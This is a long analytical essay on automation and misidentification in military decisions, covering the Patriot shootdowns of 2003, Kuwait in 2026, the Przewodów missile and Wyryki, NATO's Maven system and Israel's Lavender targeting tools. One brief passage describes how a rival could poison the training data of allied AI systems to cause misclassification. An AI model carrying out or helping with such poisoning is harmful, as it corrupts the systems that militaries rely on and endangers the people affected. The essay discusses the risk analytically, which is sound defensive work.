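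The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The crew therefore lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The board thought this picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

The British board's summary used "autonomous" to describe a battery working apart from its headquarters. Trade publications repeated the word, and FlightGlobal (2004) wrote that the system was in autonomous mode. That could suggest the weapon fired by itself, but people in the control station decided to launch.

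Several safeguards should have prevented the loss:

| Safeguard | What went wrong | Remedy proposed in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| IFF test before take-off | Mode 4 passed, and procedures did not require a test of any other mode | An IFF check with a control authority after every take-off |
| Cockpit warning of IFF failure | Some power failures may not have triggered it | A warning that covers every kind of failure |
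| Mode 1 codes | The battery had not loaded them, possibly because of its poor communications | None in the published summary |
| Return route | Its planners had not allowed for the Patriots' positions and likely arcs of fire | Closer coordination between planning and operations staff |
| Procedure for flying without IFF | The crew did not know that its IFF had failed, and the instructions were misleading | None in the published summary |

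The board listed the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but they may have made no difference, because an IFF set without power could not have answered in any mode. The board thought a power failure was the most likely reason the Tornado had not replied. There was no firm evidence that the aircraft had replied to a signal at any point in its mission. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault, but it is unclear whether it had received a reply or had reported nothing.

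Most of the safeguards therefore depended on one piece of equipment and on somebody noticing that it had failed. The same kind of common-mode failure disabled the L-1011's three engines. A route that avoided the batteries, or a headquarters that knew where the Tornado was, could have protected the crew even if the IFF equipment was not working.

### From the Tornado to the F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and destroyed its radar, but nobody was hurt. Ding, citing a history of the war, quotes one pilot as saying afterwards, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." Patriots had been locking on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots were afraid to fly near them.

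This time, the F-16 misidentified the Patriot battery. The frequent lock-ons could have caused the incident even without the loss of the Tornado.

About a week later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Ding attributes the error to several Patriot radars that were operating close together and tracking the same aircraft, so that their pulses combined to create "ghost tracks" of missiles that did not exist. If so, the additional radars caused the error instead of exposing it, much as Perrow's theory predicts for safeguards that interact.

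The ghost-track account is less certain than the British findings about the Tornado. One of Ding's two sources for it is a paper by Theodore Postol of MIT whose title includes the words "An Informed Guess". The Defense Science Board warned that investigators of the three incidents often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

The Board was more confident about the general weaknesses. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis warships did not reliably share their data or work out which of their tracks showed the same object, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Mode 4 IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board could not understand why nobody had pushed through a proper fix. With 60 batteries and 41,000 sorties, a Patriot might observe a friendly aircraft on millions of occasions, so even a very rare failure was likely to occur.

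### Two official explanations

The British and American governments published their conclusions about the Tornado on 14 May 2004. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF. Central Command also found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

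The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but found that the rules were not robust enough and had contributed to the accident. It also listed as contributing factors the classification criteria, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, the IFF procedures, the aircraft's route and the instructions to aircrew. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British and American accounts are compatible, though the American one placed the technical fault in a British aircraft, while much of the British list concerned American software and practice.

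The difference does not seem to have grown into a serious dispute. According to PBS NewsHour's *British Fighter Downed by American Patriot Missile* (2003), a British military spokesman confirmed on the day of the loss that a Patriot had engaged the aircraft, and promised steps to prevent a repeat. The two countries' investigators worked in parallel and shared evidence, and the British board had access to American witnesses. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an essay by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic, claims that the incident caused months of friction in the coalition, but it gives no source. Officials usually write politely about allies, so their reports may leave out some friction.

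By May 2004, Britain was carrying out recommendations from its board and from the head of RAF Strike Command, including the IFF check after take-off and the improved cockpit warning. The board also wanted British liaison officers at Central Command to follow up on what the Americans did about their own findings. The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control over the system's major actions. The US military later upgraded the Patriot's software and changed its displays. The F/A-18's pilot died before any of these measures were in place, though the loss of the Tornado had already shown that a Patriot could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

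### Automation bias at the console

The Patriot shootdowns are now a standard example of automation bias, and some of the evidence fits. The crews were relatively inexperienced and, according to Ding, relied too much on automated outputs. SpaceNews understood the Defense Science Board to mean that commanders had given Patriots too much autonomy, and the Board did want people to have a larger role in the system's decisions.

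But the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no evidence that the machine was wrong. The radar showed something coming towards them, it had not answered the IFF signal, and nobody at headquarters was in a position to correct them. Even an unbiased crew might have fired on the same information, especially since holding fire against a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them.

The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised recognising generic threats rather than the ones Iraq posed or the signs of a false alarm. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot units, came to a similar view. After the losses, the laboratory began a "Patriot Vigilance Project" to find out whether operators had been alert and disciplined enough. The project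 eventually covered 20 years of the Patriot's development, and it warned against blaming the operators too much.

Ding argues that even more experienced operators could not have reduced the danger much, because they would have had so little time and information. The British finding about delay counts against this. A crew that knew how many friendly aircraft were nearby, and had practised spotting false alarms, might have waited long enough for the computer to reclassify the aircraft. Better training could therefore have helped, but the crew depended on others to provide it.

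### Decisions made years earlier

Ding looks for the main cause in how the Pentagon buys software. Under what engineers call the waterfall model, a contractor first fixes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. Soldiers try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. He describes three ways in which this produces accidents:

- Designers who rarely talk to operators build confusing displays and controls.
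- They fail to discover how people will use the system in the field.
- When testing does reveal a danger, it is too late or too costly to redesign the system.

The Patriot's history has examples of each. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the panel anyway. In 1991, a Patriot failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, because of a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it.

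According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, whom Ding quotes, operational tests had already shown that a Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Nobody corrected the fault or added it to operators' training. Because the fault was known, it is hard to explain the accident by starting with the operators' actions, or to call it a normal accident in Perrow's sense. Ding accepts that the loss of the F/A-18 fits Perrow's theory better, if ghost tracks caused it, because designers could hardly have predicted them.

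Ding's study of the Vincennes is a useful comparison because the crew did not follow the machine. When the ship shot down the Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, its Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings and work it out themselves during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator showing this rate. His managers had reasonable objections, including limited screen space and the risk of overloading operators. An operator who trusted the computer more might have saved the airliner, so trusting automation less is a poor general rule.

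The procurement argument explains less about the Tornado than Ding suggests. He treats faulty IFF as central to the Patriot incidents and traces it to how the Army and the contractor Raytheon developed the system. But the battery's Mode 4 equipment was working that night, and the fault was in the British aircraft. The missing communications equipment, the unloaded codes and the badly planned route were failures of logistics and coordination in the theatre. Even Hawley, who thinks the underlying causes were decisions made years earlier, includes trainers and unit commanders among the people who made them.

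Ding's choice of cases also limits what he can prove. Three of his four are accidents, all four are American, and a fair test would include successful software from the same process. The Patriot is partly such a case, since it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas and almost certainly stopped every one. His fourth case is an Air Force planning tool that engineers, guided by users' requests, repaired within 12 hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. As Ding acknowledges, this was a single mission, and a mistake by the tool would have had milder consequences than one by a missile battery.

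In the error-passing model, software development helps to explain why the Patriot produced a wrong label and why its operators did not expect one. The conditions in Kuwait explain why nobody caught the error. A more sceptical crew alone would have addressed only a small part of either problem.

Ruzic uses the Tornado to warn about AI, but he overstates the difference between the two cases. He argues that the 2003 failure lay in a single battery, whereas an AI model with the same flaw would repeat it on every machine that ran it. The missing radio equipment was specific to that battery, but the criteria that led it to classify a descending Tornado as a missile were generic. Other Patriots presumably used them too, so shared software could already reproduce one design error in many places.

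### Three F-15Es over Kuwait in 2026

Friendly fire between allies occurred in Kuwait again on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, when three US F-15E fighters went down at about seven in the morning local time. In the US military's first statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived.

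The Wall Street Journal reported that a preliminary investigation pointed to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 as having shot down the three US F-15s, according to Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*. A US official said the pilot had fired three missiles, one at each aircraft. Before that report, the phrase "air defences" could easily have led a reader who remembered 2003 to assume that a Patriot missile battery had failed again. Kuwait acknowledged the incident and opened its own investigation.

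It is much less clear how the pilot came to treat the F-15Es as enemies. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a Romanian report based on The Moscow Times' version of the Journal's story, says that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar. This detail needs confirmation after so many retellings. It also does not establish whether the pilot, a controller on the ground or a computer first called the jets hostile.

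The alert is easy to understand. On the previous morning, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port. Radar had not detected it, and a loudspeaker had announced the all-clear about 20 minutes before the attack, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). A missed attack like this makes the next unidentified aircraft look more dangerous, though no published evidence links the two events.

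Iran gave other accounts. Its armed forces claimed to have hit a US aircraft that crashed in Kuwait, but General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that hostile fire had not brought the jets down. According to Janes, Iranian pilots told state television in June that their low-level raid on a US camp in Kuwait had so confused the Kuwaitis that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15Es. The pilots dated the raid to the second day of the war, but the F-15Es fell on the third, so any confusion would have had to last into the next day.

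The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) attributes the loss of the three jets to friendly fire, but it cites CENTCOM's statement, so it is not independent confirmation. Neither Kuwait nor the United States appears to have published a full inquiry by early December 2026. The public evidence supports the conclusion that an allied force, probably one pilot, attacked the jets by mistake. It does not establish what part, if any, automation played, and there is no finding that AI was involved.

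## The missile that fell on Poland in 2022 and NATO's shared AI systems

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile exploded on a company's premises in Przewodów, a Polish village about six kilometres from the Ukrainian border, killing two people. Because Poland belongs to NATO, its allies had to consider whether Russia had attacked the alliance. No AI failure was involved. An intelligence official and a news agency misidentified the missile, whereas in the Patriot losses of 2003 the wrong identification came from a weapon's computer.

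### From the explosion to NATO's finding

The Associated Press (AP) sent an alert shortly before 2 p.m. in Washington (8 p.m. in Poland). It quoted "a senior U.S. intelligence official" as saying that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland and killed two people. The agency added that the Polish government had not confirmed this, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*. Minutes later, Fox News also cited a "senior U.S. official," as New Kontinent recounts, and people on social media began to speculate about NATO retaliation. Neither outlet named its official, so the public could not tell whether the two were the same person or had relied on the same early report.

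AP's rules require more than one source when sources are anonymous, with rare exceptions, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation (2022). The agency withdrew the story the next day. *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error* (Bauder, 2022) reports that it also dismissed the reporter it held mainly responsible and began to review its rules. According to the correction, reproduced in Fox News' *Associated Press issues correction after reporting Russian missiles killed two people* (2022), the missiles were "Russian-made" and Ukraine had most likely fired them in its own defence. Ukraine's air defences still relied heavily on Soviet-designed missiles, so correctly identifying the type of missile did not establish who had launched it.

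Many of the leaders who would have had to agree on a response were at a G20 summit in Bali. President Joe Biden called an emergency meeting there on the Wednesday morning with the G7 and NATO leaders who were attending. Afterwards he said that the missile's trajectory made it "unlikely" that it had come from Russia, and he promised to support Poland's investigation, Kim, Miller and Balsamo (2022) reported. Three US officials, also anonymous, then said that early assessments suggested Ukrainian forces had fired the missile at an incoming Russian one, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Poland, NATO find no evidence of intentional Russian missile attack*.

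The Polish president, Andrzej Duda, then called it "highly probable" that a Ukrainian air-defence missile had caused the explosion. After the alliance's top commander, General Christopher Cavoli, and the Polish ambassador briefed the other allies at NATO's headquarters in Brussels, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, announced that preliminary analysis pointed to a Ukrainian air-defence missile (NATO, 2022). He also said there was no sign of a deliberate attack, or of Russian preparations for an offensive against NATO. The lack of preparations mattered because a deliberate attack would probably have involved military preparation and more than one missile on a village. Officers had used similar reasoning to dismiss the false warnings of 1980.

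Biden, Duda and Stoltenberg did the most in public to slow *attribution*, the judgement of who carried out an act and whether it was deliberate. They cited the missile's trajectory, the preliminary analysis and the absence of Russian preparations for an attack. Stoltenberg separated attribution from political blame, saying that the explosion was not Ukraine's fault and that Russia bore ultimate responsibility because it had started the war. This made it easier for allies to accept an unwelcome finding about a country they were arming.

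Even close allies shared the underlying evidence much more slowly than they shared the conclusion. Ukraine asked its partners for their data and for access to the site, according to DW's *Ukraine updates*. Polish prosecutors opened an inquiry on 21 November, collected wreckage and obtained an expert opinion on the missile's type, flight path and launch site. Almost two years later, Myrcha (2024), a deputy justice minister, wrote to the speaker of the Polish parliament that prosecutors were still waiting for data requested from the United States and Ukraine. Some of the delay arose because a criminal inquiry needs evidence in a form that a court can use.

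### Articles 4 and 5

Under Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty of 1949, the allies consult whenever one of them believes that the territory, political independence or security of any member is threatened. They do not have to first establish what happened or who was responsible, and consulting does not commit any of them to use force.

Article 5 treats an armed attack on one ally in Europe or North America as an attack on them all. Each ally must then help the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which can include armed force but doesn't have to. The allies have invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Much of the speculation on the night of the explosion ignored these conditions and assumed that a missile landing on Polish soil would automatically lead to war.

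Poland considered requesting consultations under Article 4 in 2022 but dropped the idea as the evidence pointed towards Ukraine's air defences, though NATO's ambassadors still met. In Perrow's terms, the explosion and a military response were loosely coupled, because several governments had to agree on what had happened before they could act together. It also helped that no more missiles followed and that many of the leaders concerned were already in one place. A second explosion an hour later could have made it much harder to wait for an investigation.

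### The drones of September 2025 and the house in Wyryki

On the night of 9 September 2025, drones flew into Poland during another Russian attack on Ukraine. Early reports put the number at about 20, but military prosecutors later found that more than 30 had come down, according to Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026). Some flew almost 300 kilometres into the country. Polish and allied aircraft shot at them, and Poland temporarily closed four airports.

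This time Poland invoked Article 4. European Pravda's *В Польше закрыли дело о повреждении дома при вторжении дронов РФ* (2026) reports that NATO had responded by 13 September with a new mission, Eastern Sentry. Russia denied that it had targeted Poland.

Something also tore open the roof of a retired couple's house in the village of Wyryki-Wola. Nobody was hurt, but pictures of the house became some of the best-known images of the incursion. Explanations of the damage changed several times:

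| Date | Account | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2025 | A drone, or debris from one, hit the house | The owner and early official statements |
| 16 September 2025 | A Polish F-16 fired an AIM-120 missile, whose guidance failed and whose warhead did not explode | Anonymous sources in Polish security agencies |
| September 2026 | An F-35 fired an AIM-9X missile, whose warhead did explode | Polish prosecutors, using a forensic laboratory, testimony and command records |

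The second account came from the newspaper Rzeczpospolita and is summarised in Meduza's *Malfunctioning missile fired from F-16 fell on Polish house* (2025). The prosecutors confirmed its main point, that a missile had hit the house, but contradicted the details. NV's *Через рік після російської атаки. У Польщі закрили справу про влучання ракети* (2026) gives their spokesman's account of the F-35. Poland had no F-35s of its own in service at home in September 2025, but Dutch ones were helping to guard its airspace, so the pilot probably flew for an ally. The Polish armed forces' operational commander gave the order to fire, according to RMF24's *Prokuratura umorzyła śledztwo ws. zniszczenia domu w Wyrykach*.

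Prosecutors closed the case because the commanders and soldiers had acted within their powers. Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026) explains that key findings are classified, so the public still does not know whether a person or the equipment failed. European Pravda called the missile "faulty" in its report on the closure. This matches the anonymous account of 2025, but the prosecutors' published findings do not establish it.

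In 2022 NATO named a likely cause within about a day. The dispute over Wyryki was mostly inside Poland, and the official explanation took a year. The president's security bureau publicly demanded an immediate explanation from the government, according to The War Zone's *Poland Investigating Whether Its F-16's AIM-120 Missile Destroyed A Home* (2025). TRT World's *Polish missile or Russian drone?* reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk replied that Russia was responsible for the damage whatever had hit the house. Stoltenberg had made a similar argument, but he named the likely cause before assigning blame.

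The delay gave Russian state media a true story to use. The state news agency TASS reported that Polish authorities had first spoken of a drone and later of an "unidentified object". It also quoted an official who thought it plausible that Polish or allied pilots had caused the damage. There is no good evidence that this weakened the alliance. The case for consultations rested on the drones, not on what had hit the house, and Eastern Sentry went ahead. In October 2026, though, military prosecutors closed the wider case without identifying who had directed the drones.

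### NATO's purchase and use of Maven

NATO already had the Maven Smart System when the drones arrived, but the prosecutors' published findings do not connect the software with Wyryki. The alliance's communications agency (NCIA) bought it from Palantir on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the part of NATO that plans and runs military operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists intelligence, targeting, planning and faster decisions among the system's intended uses.

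NATO took only six months to buy Palantir's Maven software after the first outline of what the alliance needed. Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the allies agreed to the purchase without competing bids. NATO's military headquarters said nine member states were already using Maven. Using the same software helps them work together, but a flaw in it could affect several national headquarters as well as NATO's own.

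NATO declared its Maven Smart System fully capable on 22 June 2026, and a security board approved it for the alliance's classified network, according to NATO's Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). The system can run models from several companies, including France's Mistral AI and America's Meta. NATO used Maven in a 2026 exercise that involved staff from all 32 member states. The centre's commander said that it had automated parts of the exercise itself, namely "scripting and opposition forces responses". This shows that the software can help run a large exercise, but it is weaker evidence of how well officers would judge its output in a real crisis.

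The people who run the programme give the most detailed account of its daily use. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, they report more than 10,000 users, served by a team of eight that is due to double in size. Neither that interview nor NATO's announcement gives an error rate. Vice Admiral Morley was more cautious. Janes quotes him as saying that the allies were "at the foothills of understanding" what Maven could do. He urged care over the data people put into the system and take out of it.

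### How one finding can look like several

Lin-Greenberg (2020) explains in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that allies usually share finished intelligence, such as briefings or reports. These give a judgement but generally leave out technical details that could expose how a state obtained the intelligence. Leaving them out protects secrets, but it also removes much of what another ally would need to check the judgement.

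After a hypothetical explosion like the one in Przewodów, a few years from now, Country A's software matches a faint radar track to a launch site in Belarus with 60% confidence. A's analysts report a "probable launch from Belarus" and leave out the radar data. The report appears as a symbol on a map in NATO's common picture, the shared display of what the alliance believes is happening. Country B's staff see the symbol and add the launch to their national assessment. Country C's staff use a language model to summarise the reports from A and B, and read in the summary that two allies have identified a launch from Belarus. At the next meeting in Brussels, the three countries' ambassadors report the same conclusion in good faith, although all three are relying on the same radar track.

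A standard rule of probability shows how much this matters:

*odds after the reports = odds before × (strength of each report)ⁿ*

Here *n* is the number of independent reports, and a report's strength is how many times more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the allies first put the chance of a launch from Belarus at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and each report has a strength of 4.

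| What the allies have | Odds | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Three independent reports | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| One report that arrives three times | 4 to 9 | 31% |

An ambassador who mistook the repeated report for three independent ones would be almost 90% sure of something that was probably false. The numbers are invented, and the example is inferred from how allies share intelligence, not from a known failure in NATO's software. People can make the same mistake without AI, as the case of the two anonymous officials on American news showed. AI could make it more common by producing summaries faster than anyone can trace their sources. If several countries shared a model, they would also risk common-mode failure, in which one flaw causes errors in all of their systems at once.

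Maven has a partial safeguard. A country that supplies information may attach a caveat, which limits who can see the information or how they can use it. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the programme's head of AI, told SIGNAL Media that his team can put a "not for targeting" tag in an image's metadata, the descriptive information stored with a file, so that the image does not appear when officers look for targets. Previously, NATO relied on people to remember the caveat and, for example, not forward an email. Maven also complies with two NATO standards for labelling data, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026).

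Such a tag records what people may do with an image, but not how confident the original analyst was or whether two reports came from the same picture. Software could record both, and a good record of each report's origins would be an improvement on emails. But the problem that worries Shanahan would remain if somebody read the map and wrote a new report, by hand or with a language model, without linking it to the earlier report.

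One of Lin-Greenberg's proposals is secure multiparty computation, which lets several countries feed secret data into a calculation and see only the result. It would encourage allies to share more, because none would have to reveal its sources. But an officer who sees only the result cannot tell whether it draws on three sensors or on three copies of one report, unless the designers add a separate check for duplicates.

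He also considers deliberate interference, in which a rival inserts false images into the data that trains or feeds an allied system, so that it misses military sites or mistakes civilian buildings for military ones. The rival could target the alliance member with the weakest security, and the flawed data may then affect every member's operations. Researchers have used this method to make road-sign software mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. Their experiment shows the method can work, but not that anyone has used it against NATO.

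### Whether AI makes allied decisions harder

In the Atlantic Council report *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) argues that the weaknesses military AI creates are the same in kind as existing cyber risks. An enemy can steal, corrupt or block AI systems much as it can other computer systems, but the consequences may be greater once commanders depend on AI to understand a crisis. The experts she consulted thought people were the most vulnerable part of such systems, ahead of data and algorithms, because attackers can deceive people, who also lose skills as machines take over tasks.

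Lin-Greenberg is more concerned with time and trust among governments. Allies have different interests and need time to reach agreement, and they will have less of it if AI helps both sides in a conflict act faster. They may also disagree about whether to trust an AI system's output, especially when it comes without an explanation and there is no analyst to question.

The two arguments differ mainly in emphasis. Lin-Greenberg accepts that allies have long had disputes and claims only that AI may intensify them, while Kunertova agrees that speed and opacity leave more room for misjudgement. Security practice, training and backup systems should deal with much of the problem if the weaknesses are familiar, but better security will not solve it if the main trouble is that 32 governments cannot deliberate at machine speed.

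Neither has direct evidence of how AI affects a real allied decision. Kunertova's project, funded by NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, used expert interviews, one closed workshop in Washington and imagined future scenarios. Participants considered an attack on the Baltic region by a large number of AI-enabled drones. They favoured diplomacy and electronic warfare as first responses, and the discussion suggested that targets, damage and casualties mattered more than whether the attacker used AI. This is useful evidence of what some specialists think, but ministers under pressure might decide differently.

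NATO's response to the missile that killed two people in Przewodów depended heavily on who had fired it and why, not only on the damage and casualties. An AI error about attribution could therefore be more dangerous than one about the scale of the damage. Kunertova recognises part of this problem when she warns that allies may struggle to tell foreign interference with a complex system from an ordinary malfunction.

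Lin-Greenberg relies on theory and past cases, and describes his article as a framework for later tests. He cites a US exercise in which software detected an unidentified ship, sent another sensor to look at it, chose a weapon and passed the target to a destroyer. That supports his claim about speed, but the exercise, as he describes it, involved no debate among allies. He also cites a 2018 survey in which 40% of respondents in Poland trusted AI, against 21% in Canada. The survey measured public trust in AI in general, so it is weak evidence of how generals or ministers would treat a warning.

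His best historical example partly weakens the case for pessimism. Before 1978, NATO's analysts expected the Soviet Union and its allies to need 30 days to prepare an invasion, which left NATO's leaders a week to decide on a response. Improvements in Soviet-bloc forces cut the preparation time to 14 days and the time to decide to four days. NATO adapted by improving its communications, holding more exercises and letting senior commanders order some defensive measures without waiting for politicians.

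Both authors recommend giving commanders some authority in advance. This may be the only way to shoot down an incoming missile, which would land before ministers could meet. Lin-Greenberg warns that junior commanders could use force in ways their governments did not want, and that a deception aimed at them would be more likely to succeed. Giving commanders advance authority to retaliate would be much riskier. On the evening of 15 November 2022, a commander with authority to respond to a Russian attack would have had a report of one from a senior US intelligence official, though by the next day the allies had better evidence that no such attack had happened.

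NATO could use an exercise to test whether officers mistake repeated reports for independent ones. The organisers could plant one false finding, let it reach headquarters through three countries, and count how many officers treat it as three separate findings. They could then repeat the test with the origin of each report shown on the screen.

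## Machine-generated target lists in Gaza

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the Israeli military used software to help find people and buildings to bomb in Gaza. It confirms that it has two such tools, Lavender and Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), but denies that either selects targets. Intelligence officers judged thousands of possible targets within weeks, whereas several governments had a day to work out where the one missile that exploded in Przewodów had come from. A mistake in Gaza could also kill a family even if no other government believed it.

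### From phone records to a strike

Gospel suggests buildings and other objects, while Lavender deals with people. The most detailed account of Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers. All six had served in the war, and none gave a name. They described roughly this sequence:

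1. Engineers give the software data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learns which features they share.
2. The software looks for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.
3. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.
4. An officer checks the name.
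5. A tracking tool called "Where's Daddy?" alerts an officer when the person's phone seems to have reached the family home.
6. Officers estimate how many civilians are in the building, compare the estimate with the number they may put at risk, and choose a bomb.

A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of features that such a system could use, including changing phones every few months and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, developers have examples of one group (suspected militants) but no confirmed examples of the other (civilians), so the software estimates which of the remaining people resemble the first group.

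Mistakes in the original examples therefore carry over into the scores. An officer who had worked with Lavender's developers told Abraham that their training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. The software could then treat a rescue worker's phone habits as a sign of militancy.

### 37,000 names and a 10% error rate

Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90% of the people named were affiliated with Hamas. The military then allowed officers to act on the list without examining the intelligence behind each name.

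*37,000 names × 10% wrong = 3,700 people wrongly marked*

This figure is not a count of people wrongly killed. One officer said the military had killed "thousands of people" through these lists, but none of the officers said how many of the 37,000 it attacked.

The estimate of 3,700 wrong names is also imprecise. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error would allow a true error rate of roughly 6.5% to 13.5%, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people. The threshold for marking someone as a militant can change the number of wrong names more. A senior officer, "B.", said that 37,000 was the peak and that officers lowered the threshold on days with too few targets. If 33,300 of the names were correct, the 3,700 wrong ones came from nearly 2.3 million other residents, or about one in 600. A lower threshold that wrongly marked one in 300 would produce about 7,500 wrong names, even though the software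 would still correctly classify about 99.7% of non-militants.

The error rate also depends on who counts as an operative. One officer asked whether the term covered a former member of Hamas or an unpaid helper. Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war require attackers to presume that a person is a civilian, whereas a high score creates the opposite presumption.

### The Israeli military's denial

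The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects most of this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and that it used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF 2024, updated October 2026) says that an analyst must examine the evidence independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing the military advantage and the likely civilian harm in each case. According to the document, a listing in Lavender can never be the only basis for an attack.

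The claim about prediction is hard to reconcile with a public talk by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, "Col. Yoav". According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he described a tool that "knows how to locate dangerous people" from a list of people already incriminated, and that took seconds to do what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks. He did not name the tool, so the military could answer that he meant something other than Lavender.

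The accounts of procedure may differ because the IDF sets out its rules and the officers describe what they did. For *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation, Kingsley and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. At least eight officers said that checking varied from unit to unit. Some units confirmed that a man was a militant only after hearing him discuss his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

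There is therefore good evidence that some units relied heavily on the list, but weaker evidence that the whole army did. Readers cannot tell whether the three officers who spoke to the Times were among Abraham's six sources. The two unnamed officials posed the same problem after Przewodów. Later articles add little because many repeat Abraham's figures. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders.

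### What a 20-second check can catch

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, long enough to hear whether the person on the phone was a man. The armed groups had no women members, so a woman's voice meant the software had probably made a mistake.

Such a check could catch a militant's phone in his wife's hands, but not one he had given to his son or brother, which B. called the most common kind of error. It would also miss a civilian who shared a militant's name or a policeman whose calling habits resembled a militant's. The voice is new evidence, so the check is independent, but it shows only whether the speaker is a man. In the error-passing model, its miss rate for wrongly marked men is therefore 100%.

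A longer review could have established who owned the phone and what he did. In earlier wars, officers cross-checked evidence of a person's rank, address and movements before approving an attack on him at home. They could do this because the list held only a few dozen senior people.

Proper review of all 37,000 names seems to have been possible. At 20 seconds each, checking the whole list takes 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it takes about 12,300 hours, or roughly 41 hours for each of 300 officers, and Kingsley and colleagues report that hundreds of intelligence officers were looking for targets. B. checked "dozens" of names a day, and at 20 seconds each, even 60 checks would have taken him only 20 minutes. These officers had other work, and information about where someone is soon goes out of date. Even so, the military could probably have checked the names much better by accepting a delay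 of days or weeks.

Commanders wanted targets quickly. The air force had used up much of its database of vetted targets within days, and five officers told the Times that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a set number each day. One of Abraham's sources defended the brief checks by saying that a junior militant did not justify an officer's time.

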